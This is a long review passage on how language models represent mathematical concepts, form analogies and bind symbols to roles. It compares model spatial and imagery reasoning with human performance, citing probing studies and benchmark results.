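Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, studied mathematical concepts beyond arithmetic in reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters. He first averaged a model's activations over texts about a concept, such as "group", and subtracted the average over all concepts. The resulting vectors showed how closely related two concepts are, but not which includes the other. For example, they didn't show that commutative groups are a kind of group rather than the reverse. Simple word statistics captured the closeness just as well, and steering with the vectors had little effect on what the models wrote.

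The models still represented more than these vectors showed. Gangloff fitted a linear probe to tell true statements from false ones. He trained it on statements about some structures and tested it on near misses about others, where the object belongs to a broader category but not to the one named. For example, the permutations of three objects form a group, but not a commutative one. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the probe ranked a true statement above a near miss 98% of the time, compared with 20% for a probe based on word counts.

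A further test makes it less likely that this probe read a general signal for true statements rather than something specific to algebra. Gangloff took activations from questions such as "Is *x* a group?" at the name of the object, before the model had read which structure the question was about. A direction averaged from these activations still separated members of a structure from non-members, with scores of 0.82 to 0.89 on objects he had left out of the average (0.5 is chance). The model evidently stores some properties of a mathematical object with its name. But these objects appear in textbooks, so the model could have learned the properties one by one without deriving them from definitions.

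No one has traced how a leading model produces a proof in the way that Nanda and colleagues traced how a small network adds numbers. They acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more circuits for much harder tasks. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), there is still no mathematical framework for the internal representations of the most advanced systems, and private firms give outside researchers limited access to these systems. Results from small networks are therefore most useful for suggesting what to look for in larger ones.

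Researchers could extend Gangloff's test to unfamiliar mathematics by defining a new structure in the prompt, under an invented name, and asking the model which known objects satisfy the definition. A probe fitted on existing structures would show whether the model represents membership in the new structure, which it cannot have memorized. If intervening along the probe's direction changed the model's answers as predicted, including in a later proof about the structure, that would be good evidence that the model uses what it has worked out about membership.

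## Analogies between a known and a new domain

Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by reusing its ability to do ordinary addition. When physicists meet an unfamiliar system, they often attempt a bolder kind of reuse by reasoning about it as if it were a different system they already understand.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner described how analogy works in her 1983 structure-mapping theory. An analogy pairs each object in a known domain (the base) with an object in a new one (the target) so that the relations among the objects carry over. The paired objects don't have to look alike. The theory gives most weight to relations between relations, such as one fact causing another, because these let a reasoner infer something new about the target.

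### The atom and the solar system

Gentner's classic example compares the atom with the solar system. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng et al., 2026) explains that the sun corresponds to the proton because they have the same relational role, although they have almost nothing else in common.

| Solar system | Atom | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| The sun attracts the planets | The nucleus attracts the electrons | yes |
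| The sun is about 1,000 times as heavy as the largest planet | A proton is about 1,800 times as heavy as an electron | yes, as "much heavier than" |
| The attraction keeps the planets from flying away | The attraction keeps the electrons from flying away | yes |
| The sun is hot and yellow | no counterpart | no |
| Planets attract one another | Electrons repel one another | no |
| A planet can orbit at any distance | A bound electron can have only certain energies | no |

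The third row is the most important because, in it, one relation explains another. The analogy is also quantitative up to a point. Gravity and the electric force both fall to a quarter of their strength when the distance doubles, so a physicist can reuse the mathematics of orbits. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom drew on planetary orbits in this way.

The last two rows are misleading, and so is the idea of an orbit, because classical physics predicts that a circling electron would radiate away its energy and fall into the nucleus in well under a billionth of a second. The analogy itself doesn't show which relations to drop. Testers can use these false relations to check whether a model relies on the analogy, since a model that does should make the corresponding errors, such as predicting that electrons attract one another.

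### Word arithmetic

A simpler kind of analogy became famous in 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that they could do arithmetic with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gave approximately the numbers for "queen". Suppose the first number represents royalty and the second maleness, so that "king" is (1, 1), "man" is (0, 1) and "woman" is (0, 0). The result is then (1, 0), a royal person who is not male. The difference between two words' embeddings, such as "king" minus "man", is called a vector offset.

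The original result is weaker than it looks. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) notes that Mikolov and colleagues discarded the input words before they looked for the nearest match, so "queen" could be chosen even if the sum was closest to "king".

Offsets are also weaker than structure mapping. Royalty and sex are features of individual people, which structure mapping sets aside. The person who writes the problem has already decided which words belong together. An offset could link "sun" to "planet" and "proton" to "electron", but it would not record that attraction explains the orbit or how the attraction changes with distance.

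### The dispute over letter puzzles

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with 57 students on puzzles such as "If 'abcd' becomes 'abce', what does 'ijkl' become?" GPT-3 did better overall. It also matched or exceeded people on a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test that involves completing a grid of patterns. Webb and his co-authors concluded that analogical reasoning had emerged in language models without special training.

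GPT-3's training text contained the ordinary alphabet many times, so critics tested the model on letter-string analogies that used a reordered, or synthetic, alphabet. Suppose the order is m, q, a, t, z. If "mqa" becomes "mqt", then "qat" should become "qaz", but a solver who slips back to the ordinary alphabet will answer "qau". In *Response* (2023), Hodel and West found that GPT-3's accuracy fell sharply on most types of problem with a synthetic alphabet and larger steps between letters, while people still did well. In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found the same contrast between people and GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

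In their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu let a language model run code for auxiliary steps such as counting, and its accuracy on altered alphabets improved. They took this to mean that the models had understood the relation but could not count reliably through an unfamiliar sequence.

Newer models have made this dispute largely moot. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models 1,200 problems each in a scrambled alphabet. GPT-5.4 solved 99.2% when the letters were one place apart and 97.3% when they were two apart. GLM-5.3 fell from 58.7% to 29.5%, below the 51.5% people scored on the two-place problems in an earlier study. The best models can clearly handle an altered alphabet, but each puzzle shows the relation in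 a worked example and needs only one short operation.

### Finding a relation and applying it

In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) studied the internals of three open models as the models completed sentences such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to". The researchers excluded analogies if a model lacked the necessary facts or could complete them without the first pair. From the rest, they selected 500 analogies that the model got right and 500 that it got wrong, separately for each model.

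The researchers first blocked attention from the end of the sentence to earlier words. Blocking attention to "Persuasion" made little difference, but blocking attention to "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers often changed the answer. The researchers then inserted the activations for these names into other prompts that led the model to describe in words what the activations contained. The descriptions included correct facts about the person or book whether or not the model had solved the analogy, but the relation "author of" appeared much less often when the model had failed.

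Lee and colleagues then tried two repairs on the analogies that the model got wrong. They first replaced the first pair with one from an analogy with the same relation that the model had solved. If that didn't help, they copied the activations for the second name, "Jane Austen", to the word "as", which links the two halves of the sentence.

| Repair | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
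| New first pair (share of all failures fixed) | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| Copying (share of the remaining failures fixed) | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| Both repairs together (share of all failures fixed) | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

The first repair suggests that the model had not extracted the relation from the original pair, and the second that it had extracted the relation but had not transferred it to the new pair. Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who mostly struggle to find the relation but apply it fairly easily once they have found it.

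Both figures probably overstate how well the explanation works. The researchers tried many combinations of layers for the copying and reported the best one. They did not test whether a new first pair from another failed analogy would have helped as much. The repairs also covered only three relations, such as a country's official language, and left between 38% and 50% of the failures unexplained.

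### How a mapping forms during training

Lee and colleagues studied models that were already trained, whereas Minegishi and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on two sets of ten invented entities. Each ordered pair in the first set had a relation label, and the corresponding pair in the second set had the same label. The transformers were also trained on which entities matched across the sets, except for one match that they had to infer from the relations.

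The network first memorized its training facts, then learned to combine two relations, and only later found the missing counterpart. By then, corresponding entities had moved closer together in the embeddings, as measured by Dirichlet energy. The network found the answer by adding a fixed vector:

*e*_target ≈ *e*_source + *f*

where *e*_source and *e*_target are the vectors for the two entities and *f* is the vector for a symbol that means "find the counterpart". This is the same arithmetic as with "king" and "queen", but it has a better claim to be an analogy, since the network had to use relations to place the withheld pair.

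The task was still much easier than a real analogy. Each set had 90 ordered pairs, and the researchers drew their labels from 10,000 possibilities, so almost every label marked a single pair and showed which entities corresponded. With only 100 labels, the ability did not emerge. Physics is more like the 100-label case, because a few relations, such as "attracts" and "is heavier than", hold among many objects.

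Minegishi and colleagues also gave two Gemma 2 models a small version of the task in their prompts. In the later layers, the activations for corresponding entities drew closer together as the correct answer became more probable. The researchers acknowledge that most of this evidence is correlational. As with the hidden word grids, the closeness may be partly a by-product of copying.

*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) presents a theory of how learning about one thing can carry over to another. Suppose a network learns that chairs are for resting, that sofas are for resting and that sofas are furniture. The first two facts require the same answer, so training pushes the activations for "chair" and "sofa" in the same direction. Once they are nearly parallel, whatever the network learns about sofas also applies to chairs, so it classifies chairs as furniture.

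Xu and colleagues proved that, for a simplified transformer, this works if the network learns all the facts together or learns the shared property first. It fails if the network learns that sofas are furniture before learning that they are for resting. Their experiments showed the same pattern.

| Network | All facts together | Shared property first | Shared property last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained on invented facts | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
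| Llama-3-1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

In GPT-2, the cosine similarity between the two entities' activations was 0.995, 0.80 and 0.43 in the three conditions. The other models had been trained on a lot of text about furniture, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the success rates. In the largest model, the researchers saw the pattern clearly only after they kept just the strongest fifth of the activations at certain words.

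This mechanism is closer to resemblance than to structure mapping. A network that relies on it could misclassify a whale as a fish because both have fins and live in the sea. In an analogy between the solar system and the atom, it would not transfer facts from the sun to the proton, because the two lack the shared properties it depends on.

### Analogies that a probe finds

A model might represent an analogy but fail to report it. Lee and colleagues tested for such representations with short stories. Given one story, the model had to choose between another with the same underlying point and one that merely shared many of its nouns. Linear probes on layers 20 to 30 distinguished the two with an average accuracy of 82.9%.

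The researchers also measured how well the words of two stories lined up. They counted two words as matched if each was the other's closest counterpart in the activations, then divided the number of matches by the length of the shorter story. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". The first story lined up better with the analogous story than with the distractor when the model chose correctly, and usually the reverse when it chose wrongly. These one-to-one matches resemble those in Gentner's theory, but similar grammar could also produce them, and the researchers did not test whether disrupting them changed the model's choice.

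In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) report a large gap between what a probe finds and what a model can state. They used 80 Latin sermons by Augustine in which an expert had marked phrases that parallel one another in form and meaning. Given one phrase, the model or probe had to rank the others by how parallel they were. A score of 1 means all the true parallels came first. The second task was to find stories that illustrate the same proverb.

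| Method | Parallel phrases | Stories with the same proverb |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear probe on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| The same model, asked directly | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2, asked directly | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, asked directly | 0.91 | 0.82 |

The first column may not show that the small model recognizes parallels it cannot report, because the probe may have detected little more than position. Parallel phrases tend to be next to each other in a sermon, and a ranking based only on distance scored 0.98, higher than the probe. The model's prompts listed the candidates in random order, so it could not use position, and the two scores do not measure the same ability.

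The gap disappears on stories, where adjacency doesn't help. When asked directly, the small model ranked a true match above a false one only 49% of the time, no better than guessing. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did far better, but only their developers can probe their activations.

### Symbols bound to roles

To map the solar system onto the atom, a model must represent which object orbits which. Representing the words "planet", "orbits" and "sun" is not enough, because "the planet orbits the sun" and "the sun orbits the planet" contain the same words.

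Suppose a network represents "sun" as (2, 1) and "planet" as (0, 3). If it simply adds them, it gets (2, 4) for both sentences. It can keep them apart by binding each symbol, or filler, to a role. Let the role of centre be (1, 0) and the role of orbiting body be (0, 1). Multiplying each number in a filler by each number in its role gives a small grid, and the network adds the grids. For "the planet orbits the sun", the sum has (2, 1) in its first column and (0, 3) in its second. For the reverse sentence, the columns change places. In general, the activations are

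*h* = *W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + *b*

where each *f* is a filler, each *r* is its role and ⊗ is the multiplication just described. *W* and *b* stretch, rotate and shift the result, so the columns are no longer visible, but later layers can still recover which filler has which role.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether real networks work this way. They fitted this equation to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. They then replaced the model's activations for the input at every layer with the values from the equation. The model's accuracy changed by no more than 2.4 percentage points on any task.

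Editing single parts of the equation also usually changed the model's behavior as predicted. When the researchers changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 inside the model, it answered −34 instead of −14. When they moved "polite" from the object of a sentence to the subject, the model behaved as though it had read the sentence that way. Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the predicted answer 90% of the time on average. In most tasks, the equation also worked for filler-role combinations that the researchers had left out when fitting it. The model therefore seems to build these combinations systematically instead of storing each one separately.

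Role binding also explains why vector offsets work. Zhang and McCoy give the example of a network that reads short lists of numbers. Changing 2, 1, 7 to 2, 5, 7 and changing 3, 1, 0 to 3, 5, 0 both replace a 1 with a 5 in the second role. The unchanged numbers cancel when the vectors are subtracted, so the two offsets are equal. In small networks trained to copy or reverse such lists, this arithmetic picked out the right list 99.2% of the time.

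Such an offset changes only one filler, whereas a structural analogy keeps the roles and replaces all the fillers, such as the sun with the nucleus and the planets with electrons. This can work only if the model uses the same roles in both domains. McCoy and colleagues did not test whether models do so, and the roles that fitted GPT-OSS best were specific to each task, such as a letter's place in the list assigned to a particular variable. The researchers also chose the candidate roles themselves, which would be difficult in a domain nobody understands yet.

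The choice of tool matters here too. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) could read who did what to whom almost perfectly from the full activations of three open models, but not from the part of them that the Jacobian lens captures.

### From puzzles to physics

None of this evidence yet shows a model drawing an analogy between distant domains. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) counts two domains as distant if they study fundamentally different phenomena and have little or no traditional overlap, such as physics and economics. The pairs of books and authors share a relation that the model has encountered many times, and chairs and sofas are closely related. Minegishi and colleagues use two sets that match exactly, and acknowledge that their task does not capture distance between domains. The stories come closest because they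 cross subjects, but no one can use a shared moral to calculate anything.

Even two areas of physics would be a harder test than these. A weight on a spring and a simple electrical circuit obey equations of the same form:

*m* *x*″ + *k* *x* = 0 and *L* *q*″ + *q*/*C* = 0

Here *m* is the mass, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *x* the weight's position. *L* is the circuit's inductance, *C* its capacitance and *q* the charge. The two marks stand for acceleration or its electrical equivalent. Mass corresponds to inductance, but stiffness corresponds to 1/*C*. Quadrupling the stiffness therefore halves the time of each oscillation, while quadrupling the capacitance doubles it. A solver who paired stiffness with capacitance because both describe how a component stores energy would wrongly predict that a larger capacitance makes the circuit oscillate faster.

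Textbooks teach this analogy, so a tester would have to disguise the circuit as an invented system. The tester could then alter the activations that link mass to the period of oscillation in spring problems. If the model relied on the analogy, the same alteration should distort its answers about the disguised inductance but not about unrelated quantities. Buehler's study of materials came closest to this test, but the activations he copied between mechanisms probably carried only a general signal favoring one answer over the other.

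Such a test would still give the model a suitable base. James Clerk Maxwell had to find his own when he used fluids and mechanical systems to reason about electromagnetism. Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, note that earlier work on the mechanisms of analogy had models classify or compare given pairs instead of producing analogies. They asked ten models for ten varied analogies to each of many sentences, and each set of ten analogies usually fell into only about two groups by subject. The most varied model, Grok-4.5, averaged 3.5 groups. The sentences came from everyday stories and metaphors, and another language model grouped the analogies, so the result may not hold for physics. If it does, a model could apply analogies well but seldom produce the right one.

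## Comparison with human spatial and visual reasoning

A person can picture the fluids and machinery in Maxwell's analogies. Mental imagery is the experience or use of picture-like representations of things that are not in view. Many mathematicians and physicists report relying on it, and language models now solve some tasks that psychologists designed to require it. Either these models have something like an image, or the tasks never required one. Psychologists debated the same two possibilities in people long before language models existed.

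### Mental rotation

In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of pictures of objects built from cubes and asked whether the objects were identical or mirror images. Response time rose in proportion to the angle between the objects. According to *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), the increase corresponded to turning an object at about 60° a second. Turning an object in depth took no longer than turning it in the plane of the page, even though a turn in depth changes the picture far more. People therefore seem to have worked with the object's three-dimensional shape rather than the flat picture.

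A steady rise in response time could come from imagining a shape turning continuously or in many small steps. In 1976, Lynn Cooper asked people to imagine a shape turning and then showed them a test shape partway through. They responded quickly if the test shape was at the orientation the imagined shape should have reached by then, and more slowly the further it was from that orientation. This is good evidence that the imagined shape passed through the orientations in between.

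People may also rotate mental images in jumps. Khazoum and colleagues analysed how 15 people compared objects like Shepard and Metzler's in virtual reality. The participants could turn one object with a thumbstick, but it disappeared from view while it turned. They made about one turn per comparison, averaging 73°, and usually stopped within 45° of a match without lining the objects up exactly. The researchers infer that people choose a turn by comparing rough descriptions of the objects, such as which way each arm points, but carry it out on a spatial representation. A network they built to work this way reproduced people's accuracy and response times well. So the two kinds of representation can work together, although the brain may combine them differently.

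### Pictures or descriptions

The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn argued that mental images preserve the spatial layout of what they represent, as pictures do. In one of his experiments, people memorized a map of an island and then took longer to shift their attention between landmarks that were farther apart. Zenon Pylyshyn argued from 1973 onwards that people reason with descriptions. He attributed the response times to people's tacit knowledge that traveling farther takes longer, which leads them to reproduce the delay when they imagine the movement. On his view, the picture that people experience plays no part in their reasoning, just as some of the quantities that probes find in a network play no part in its computation.

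*Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) recounts that the dispute seemed largely settled in favour of pictures, at least for most people, until research on aphantasia reopened it. People with aphantasia, between 1% and 4% of the population, report no conscious mental imagery. They do almost as well as everyone else on imagery tasks, which they should fail if the tasks required pictures. Many say they use verbal strategies.

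People with aphantasia might still have images without being aware of them. Or imagery may consist of two abilities, one for what objects look like and one for where they are, and people with aphantasia may lack only the first. When they draw a scene from memory, they leave out more objects than other people do but place the rest accurately. Similarly, a model with a map of positions could solve many imagery tasks without representing what anything looks like.

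### What mathematicians report

The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard asked colleagues how they thought and published the answers in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945). Most of the mathematicians he asked in America said they used vague images and avoided words, and often algebraic signs. Albert Einstein replied that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking. He worked with visual and muscular elements and had to search for words afterwards.

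Hadamard described the mental images he used for Euclid's proof that some prime is larger than 11. The proof multiplies the primes up to 11 and adds 1, which gives 2,311. Dividing 2,311 by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors are all larger than 11. Hadamard pictured the primes as a confused mass, their product as a point some distance away, and the next number as a second point just beyond the first. These images do not show the remainders, so they cannot prove the result. Hadamard thought they helped him keep the whole argument in mind at once.

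Such reports are uncertain evidence because people have poor access to their own mental processes. Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene (2016) instead scanned the brains of 15 professional mathematicians and 15 other academics of equal standing while they judged whether spoken statements were true. In the mathematicians, advanced mathematics, including algebra as well as geometry, activated regions on both sides of the brain that also respond to numbers and simple arithmetic. Language areas were largely inactive. In 2018, Amalric, Dehaene and a colleague found much the same network in three blind mathematicians, one of them blind from birth.

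Advanced mathematics seems to rely little on the brain's language areas, and people can learn it with little or no visual experience. But the location of brain activity does not show whether the representation there is a picture, a map or a set of symbols.

### Artificial Phantasia

In 1989, Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah devised a task to test whether people can recognize something new in a mental image. McCarty and Morales adapted it for language models. One item goes as follows:

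1. Imagine a capital D.
2. Rotate it 90 degrees to the left.
3. Attach a capital J to the bottom centre.

The result looks like an umbrella. The straight edge of the D moves from the left to the bottom, the curve forms a dome above it, and the J is the handle.

McCarty and Morales used 12 of the original items and wrote 48 new ones, which the models cannot have memorized. In one, a capital B and its mirror image share a vertical line with a small v on top, which makes a butterfly. The models received the instructions as text, and 100 people heard them as recordings. Each person solved 15 items without drawing.

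Several answers can be reasonable, so 376 other people rated how well each answer described a drawing of the final shape, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). The final score is the average of their ratings and the authors' own. The table gives scores from the revised version of the study. The percentages show where each score falls on the scale from 1 (0%) to 5 (100%), not how many answers were correct.

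| | Mean score | Position between 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 | 59% |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 | 58% |
| o3 | 3.13 | 53% |
| People | 2.85 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 | 41% |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 | 15% |

The top three models clearly beat the human average. The researchers also count o3, but its lead does not reach the threshold they set to correct for multiple comparisons.

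McCarty and Morales argue that the models solve these items by propositional reasoning, which means working with descriptions. GPT-5's score fell from 3.35 to 2.04 when they reduced its reasoning to the minimum, so the written steps evidently help. Human participants with more vivid imagery did no better, and the only participant who reported no imagery came fifth out of 100.

The umbrella item shows how this could work. A model can describe the D as "straight edge on the left, curve on the right". A quarter turn counterclockwise changes "left" to "bottom" and "right" to "top". The only other fact needed is that a dome with a hook below it looks like an umbrella, and a model could have learned that from text.

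The same scores have other possible explanations. The best models were also trained on images, and may have stored visual knowledge in a language-like form that a model trained only on text would lack. A version of Qwen 3 trained on images scored higher (1.99) than Qwen 3 itself, but the difference was not significant, so the comparison was inconclusive.

A model could also use its activations to track the layout of the shapes while it writes, much as Llama formed a map of a hidden word grid. Longer reasoning might then help by giving the model more chances to update the map. Tracking the shapes this way would be closer to spatial imagery than to reasoning with sentences.

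The researchers think picture-like representations are unlikely, partly because image generators are bad at combining shapes. When o3 had to draw each step with OpenAI's image generator, its score fell to 2.77. This is weak evidence against internal pictures, since a person who draws badly may still imagine well.

The activations could help decide between these readings. A researcher could probe them for the position of the D's straight edge after each instruction, change the encoded position, and check whether the model then describes a different object. Outside researchers could do this only with the open models in the study, which all scored below the human average.

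### Response times and model errors

People often handle harder spatial problems by taking longer. In September 2025, Budny, Ghods and colleagues tested whether vision-language models, which accept both images and text, fail on the problems that take people longest (*Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*). They used four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

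In the rotation task, people and models judged whether two letters were the same or mirror images. The models made more errors at the angles that took people longer, with a correlation of −0.88 between human response time and model accuracy for angles up to 90°. In another task, where they had to find which of six figures broke a geometric rule, the correlation was −0.73 across 37 rules. The researchers conclude that the models cannot work through an image step by step.

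The correlations alone do not establish this, because hard problems tend to slow people down and cause errors in almost any solver. The same data also show a similarity, since people's accuracy on the geometric rules correlated with the models' at 0.75.

Counting gives better evidence. The models counted overlapping shapes much more accurately when each had its own colour, but colour did not make people significantly faster or more accurate. Different colours let a model name the shapes one at a time in its text. Models trained to reason counted separate, differently coloured shapes correctly 99.7% of the time, but this training did not significantly help with overlapping shapes. OpenAI's o3 also solved the letter task almost perfectly once it could rotate and crop the images with a tool, so its difficulty had probably been in rotating the letters.

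### A tool that does the rotating

A rotation tool helps much less with solid objects. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, first posted in March 2026, Hayashi and Hirata connected GPT-5.2 to a program that stores three-dimensional objects, rotates them on command and returns pictures. Each of the 40 problems showed a stack of cubes, and the task was to pick which of three other stacks could not be a rotation of it.

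| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without the tool | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 with the tool | 50% to 62.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with instructions to search views from a full turn | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with a command that puts the objects in matching positions | 85% to 97.5% |
| People, in an earlier study | 79.2% |

The last GPT-5.2 condition shows that the model could usually tell whether two stacks were the same once it saw them from the same angle. It could not reliably turn them to the same angle itself. In a separate test, it had up to 12 attempts to turn one object until it matched another, and succeeded in 14 of 80 cases. When the researchers turned an object by 15° in each of six directions, GPT-5.2 identified the direction correctly only once. In one case, it said that an object had turned up, citing its visible top, when the object had turned down.

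Hayashi and Hirata conclude that the model lacks the basic perception needed to make use of an imagery tool. On 40 problems, it gave at most five more correct answers with the tool than without it. VGGT, a specialized vision network, recovered the rotation in 41 of 80 pairs of pictures. VGGT is also a transformer, so the architecture does not rule out this ability, and GPT-5.2's training may explain the failure. Some researchers are trying to build images into the reasoning itself by training models to produce latent visual tokens.

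### Human and model scores in 2026

Newer models match or beat people on some spatial tests and score far below them on others. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) combines published benchmarks into overall scores and takes its human results from the same benchmarks. In *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the test-taker sees a scene and must imagine one object moving, for instance to judge whether it would end up closer to a second object or a third.

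Several papers test rotation and perspective. *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs of products on a turntable in eight tasks, such as estimating how far an object has turned. *4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) adapts a clinical memory test in which people must recognize a landscape from a new viewpoint. *SpatialSkill* (2026) includes scores for taking another perspective in city scenes, and *Spatial-IQ* (2026) includes scores for mental rotation by 90°.

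| Test | Published | People (%) | Best model tested (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | September 2026 | 95.8 | 96.0 (GPT-6 Astra) | Rasheed and colleagues |
| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions or across views | September 2026 | 94.1 | 89.6 (GPT-6 Astra) | Rasheed and colleagues |
| Imagined moves in real scenes | November 2026 | 77.2 | 89.9 (GPT-6 Astra) | Liu and colleagues |
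| Imagined moves in simulated scenes | November 2026 | 64.2 | 60.2 (GPT-6 Astra) | Liu and colleagues |
| Object rotation | October 2026 | 81.8 | 54.4 (GPT-5.4) | Wang and colleagues |
| Landscapes from a new viewpoint | September 2026 | 82 | 39 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | Frey |
| Perspective in city scenes | September 2026 | 87.4 | 51.9 | *SpatialSkill* |
| Mental rotation by 90° | July 2026 | 46.4 | 40.1 (a Claude model) | *Spatial-IQ* |

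The table leaves out models trained specially for a test. For example, three small open models trained on simulated scenes scored about 76% on similar scenes in FlowBench, well above the human score.

Two further studies found that models did worse than people at mental rotation. In June 2026, *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared models with children and found that every model scored close to chance on mental rotation. In October, *Agentic AI with Structured CoT for Enhancing AI's Spatial Intelligence* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 scored below the 63.6% that 1,022 students had averaged on the Purdue rotation test in an earlier study.

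The gaps in the table depend on the model as well as the task. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Frey tested GPT-6 Astra, which has the best results elsewhere, so the gaps they found might be smaller with that model. But FlowBench only involves sliding objects, so GPT-6 Astra's success there is no evidence that it can rotate them.

The human scores also come from very different samples. FlowBench tested twelve volunteers from the researchers' laboratory, while Frey's figure appears to come from one person.

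None of these scores isolates paper folding, another classic test of imagery. *Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data* (2026) describes the standard version, in which people see a folded sheet with a hole through all its layers and choose among five pictures of the unfolded sheet. A solver can find the answer with coordinates. If the hole is three centimetres to the right of a fold, unfolding the sheet adds another hole three centimetres to the left. A high score would therefore not show that a model uses an image.

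### Failing to see or failing to transform

A model can fail a rotation problem because it misread the picture or because it could not carry out the rotation. Frey used control questions to distinguish these causes. A test-taker studied a landscape with four peaks and then had to find it among four pictures with new colours and textures. The viewpoint stayed the same in the 20 control questions and moved by 45° to 180° in the other 80.

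| | Same viewpoint | New viewpoint | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 31% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65% | 39% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 90% | 19% | 33% |

Random guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini have almost the same total score, but GPT-5.6 Luna failed to recognize landscapes only when the viewpoint changed, while Gemini often failed even when the viewpoint stayed the same.

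Frey then replaced the wrong answers with landscapes whose layouts differed more from the right one. The typical difference between the right layout and the closest wrong one rose from 6.8 to 31.4 metres. On questions with a new viewpoint, Gemini's accuracy rose to 85% and GPT-5.6 Luna's to 55%. Frey concludes that these models have a coarse map of the landscape. However, the models could also have used a simpler cue, such as how widely the peaks are spread, to reject the layouts that differed more.

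As a different control, Liu and colleagues showed the models a picture of the scene after the move and asked the same question. In real scenes, GPT-6 Astra scored 3.1 points lower when it had to imagine the result than when it could see it. For Claude Fable 5.1, the difference was 5 points with little reasoning and 1.4 with the most. Most of both models' errors remained even when they could see the result. In the simulated scenes, seeing the result didn't help the leading models, because they misjudged distances in the picture. So people's small lead in those scenes isn't evidence that they imagine the moves better.

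*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) applies the same idea to rotation. It compares how well nine open models read a picture that is already upside down with how well they predict what a picture will show after a half turn. Every model predicted poorly. When the models had to pick the rotated version from several pictures, they did about as well as guessing, or worse.

A model can also have the information in its activations and still answer incorrectly. Wang and colleagues asked people and models whether an object had turned by a small, medium or large angle. People were right 88.9% of the time and GPT-5.4 53.1%. In three open models, a linear probe on the activations just before the answer scored 17 to 19 points higher than the models did, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. This comparison favours the probe because it was trained on examples with the right answers, while the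 models were given none.

The researchers then trained a small decoder on other objects to read the rotation from the models' visual activations, and gave the models its readings as text. Average accuracy across all eight tasks rose by 7.9 to 12.6 points, so the models had evidently not been fully using the information in their own activations.

### Comparing patterns of error

Errors can show differences between people and models that total scores hide. In one task, Wang and colleagues asked for the exact angle by which an object had been rotated, using nine angles equally often. People were right only 56.5% of the time, but most of their errors were near misses, such as 30° for 45°. Three open models answered 0°, 90° or 180° in 92% to nearly 100% of cases, although these angles were correct in only a third. They did the same when the researchers removed the pictures. The models could tell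 whether an object had turned, but their answers otherwise mostly reflected a bias toward these three angles.

Frey's landscapes show a similar contrast. The human participant made 14 errors, and in 10 of them chose the landscape most like the right one. The models' 1,092 errors were spread almost evenly over the three wrong answers, as though the layout made no difference.

The models' combined accuracy was also lower at 135° (15%) than at 180° (23%). If they were turning the landscape in steps, 180° should be hardest. Frey suggests that they may instead be matching a mirror image of the original scene, which partly works at 180° but leads to errors at 135°.

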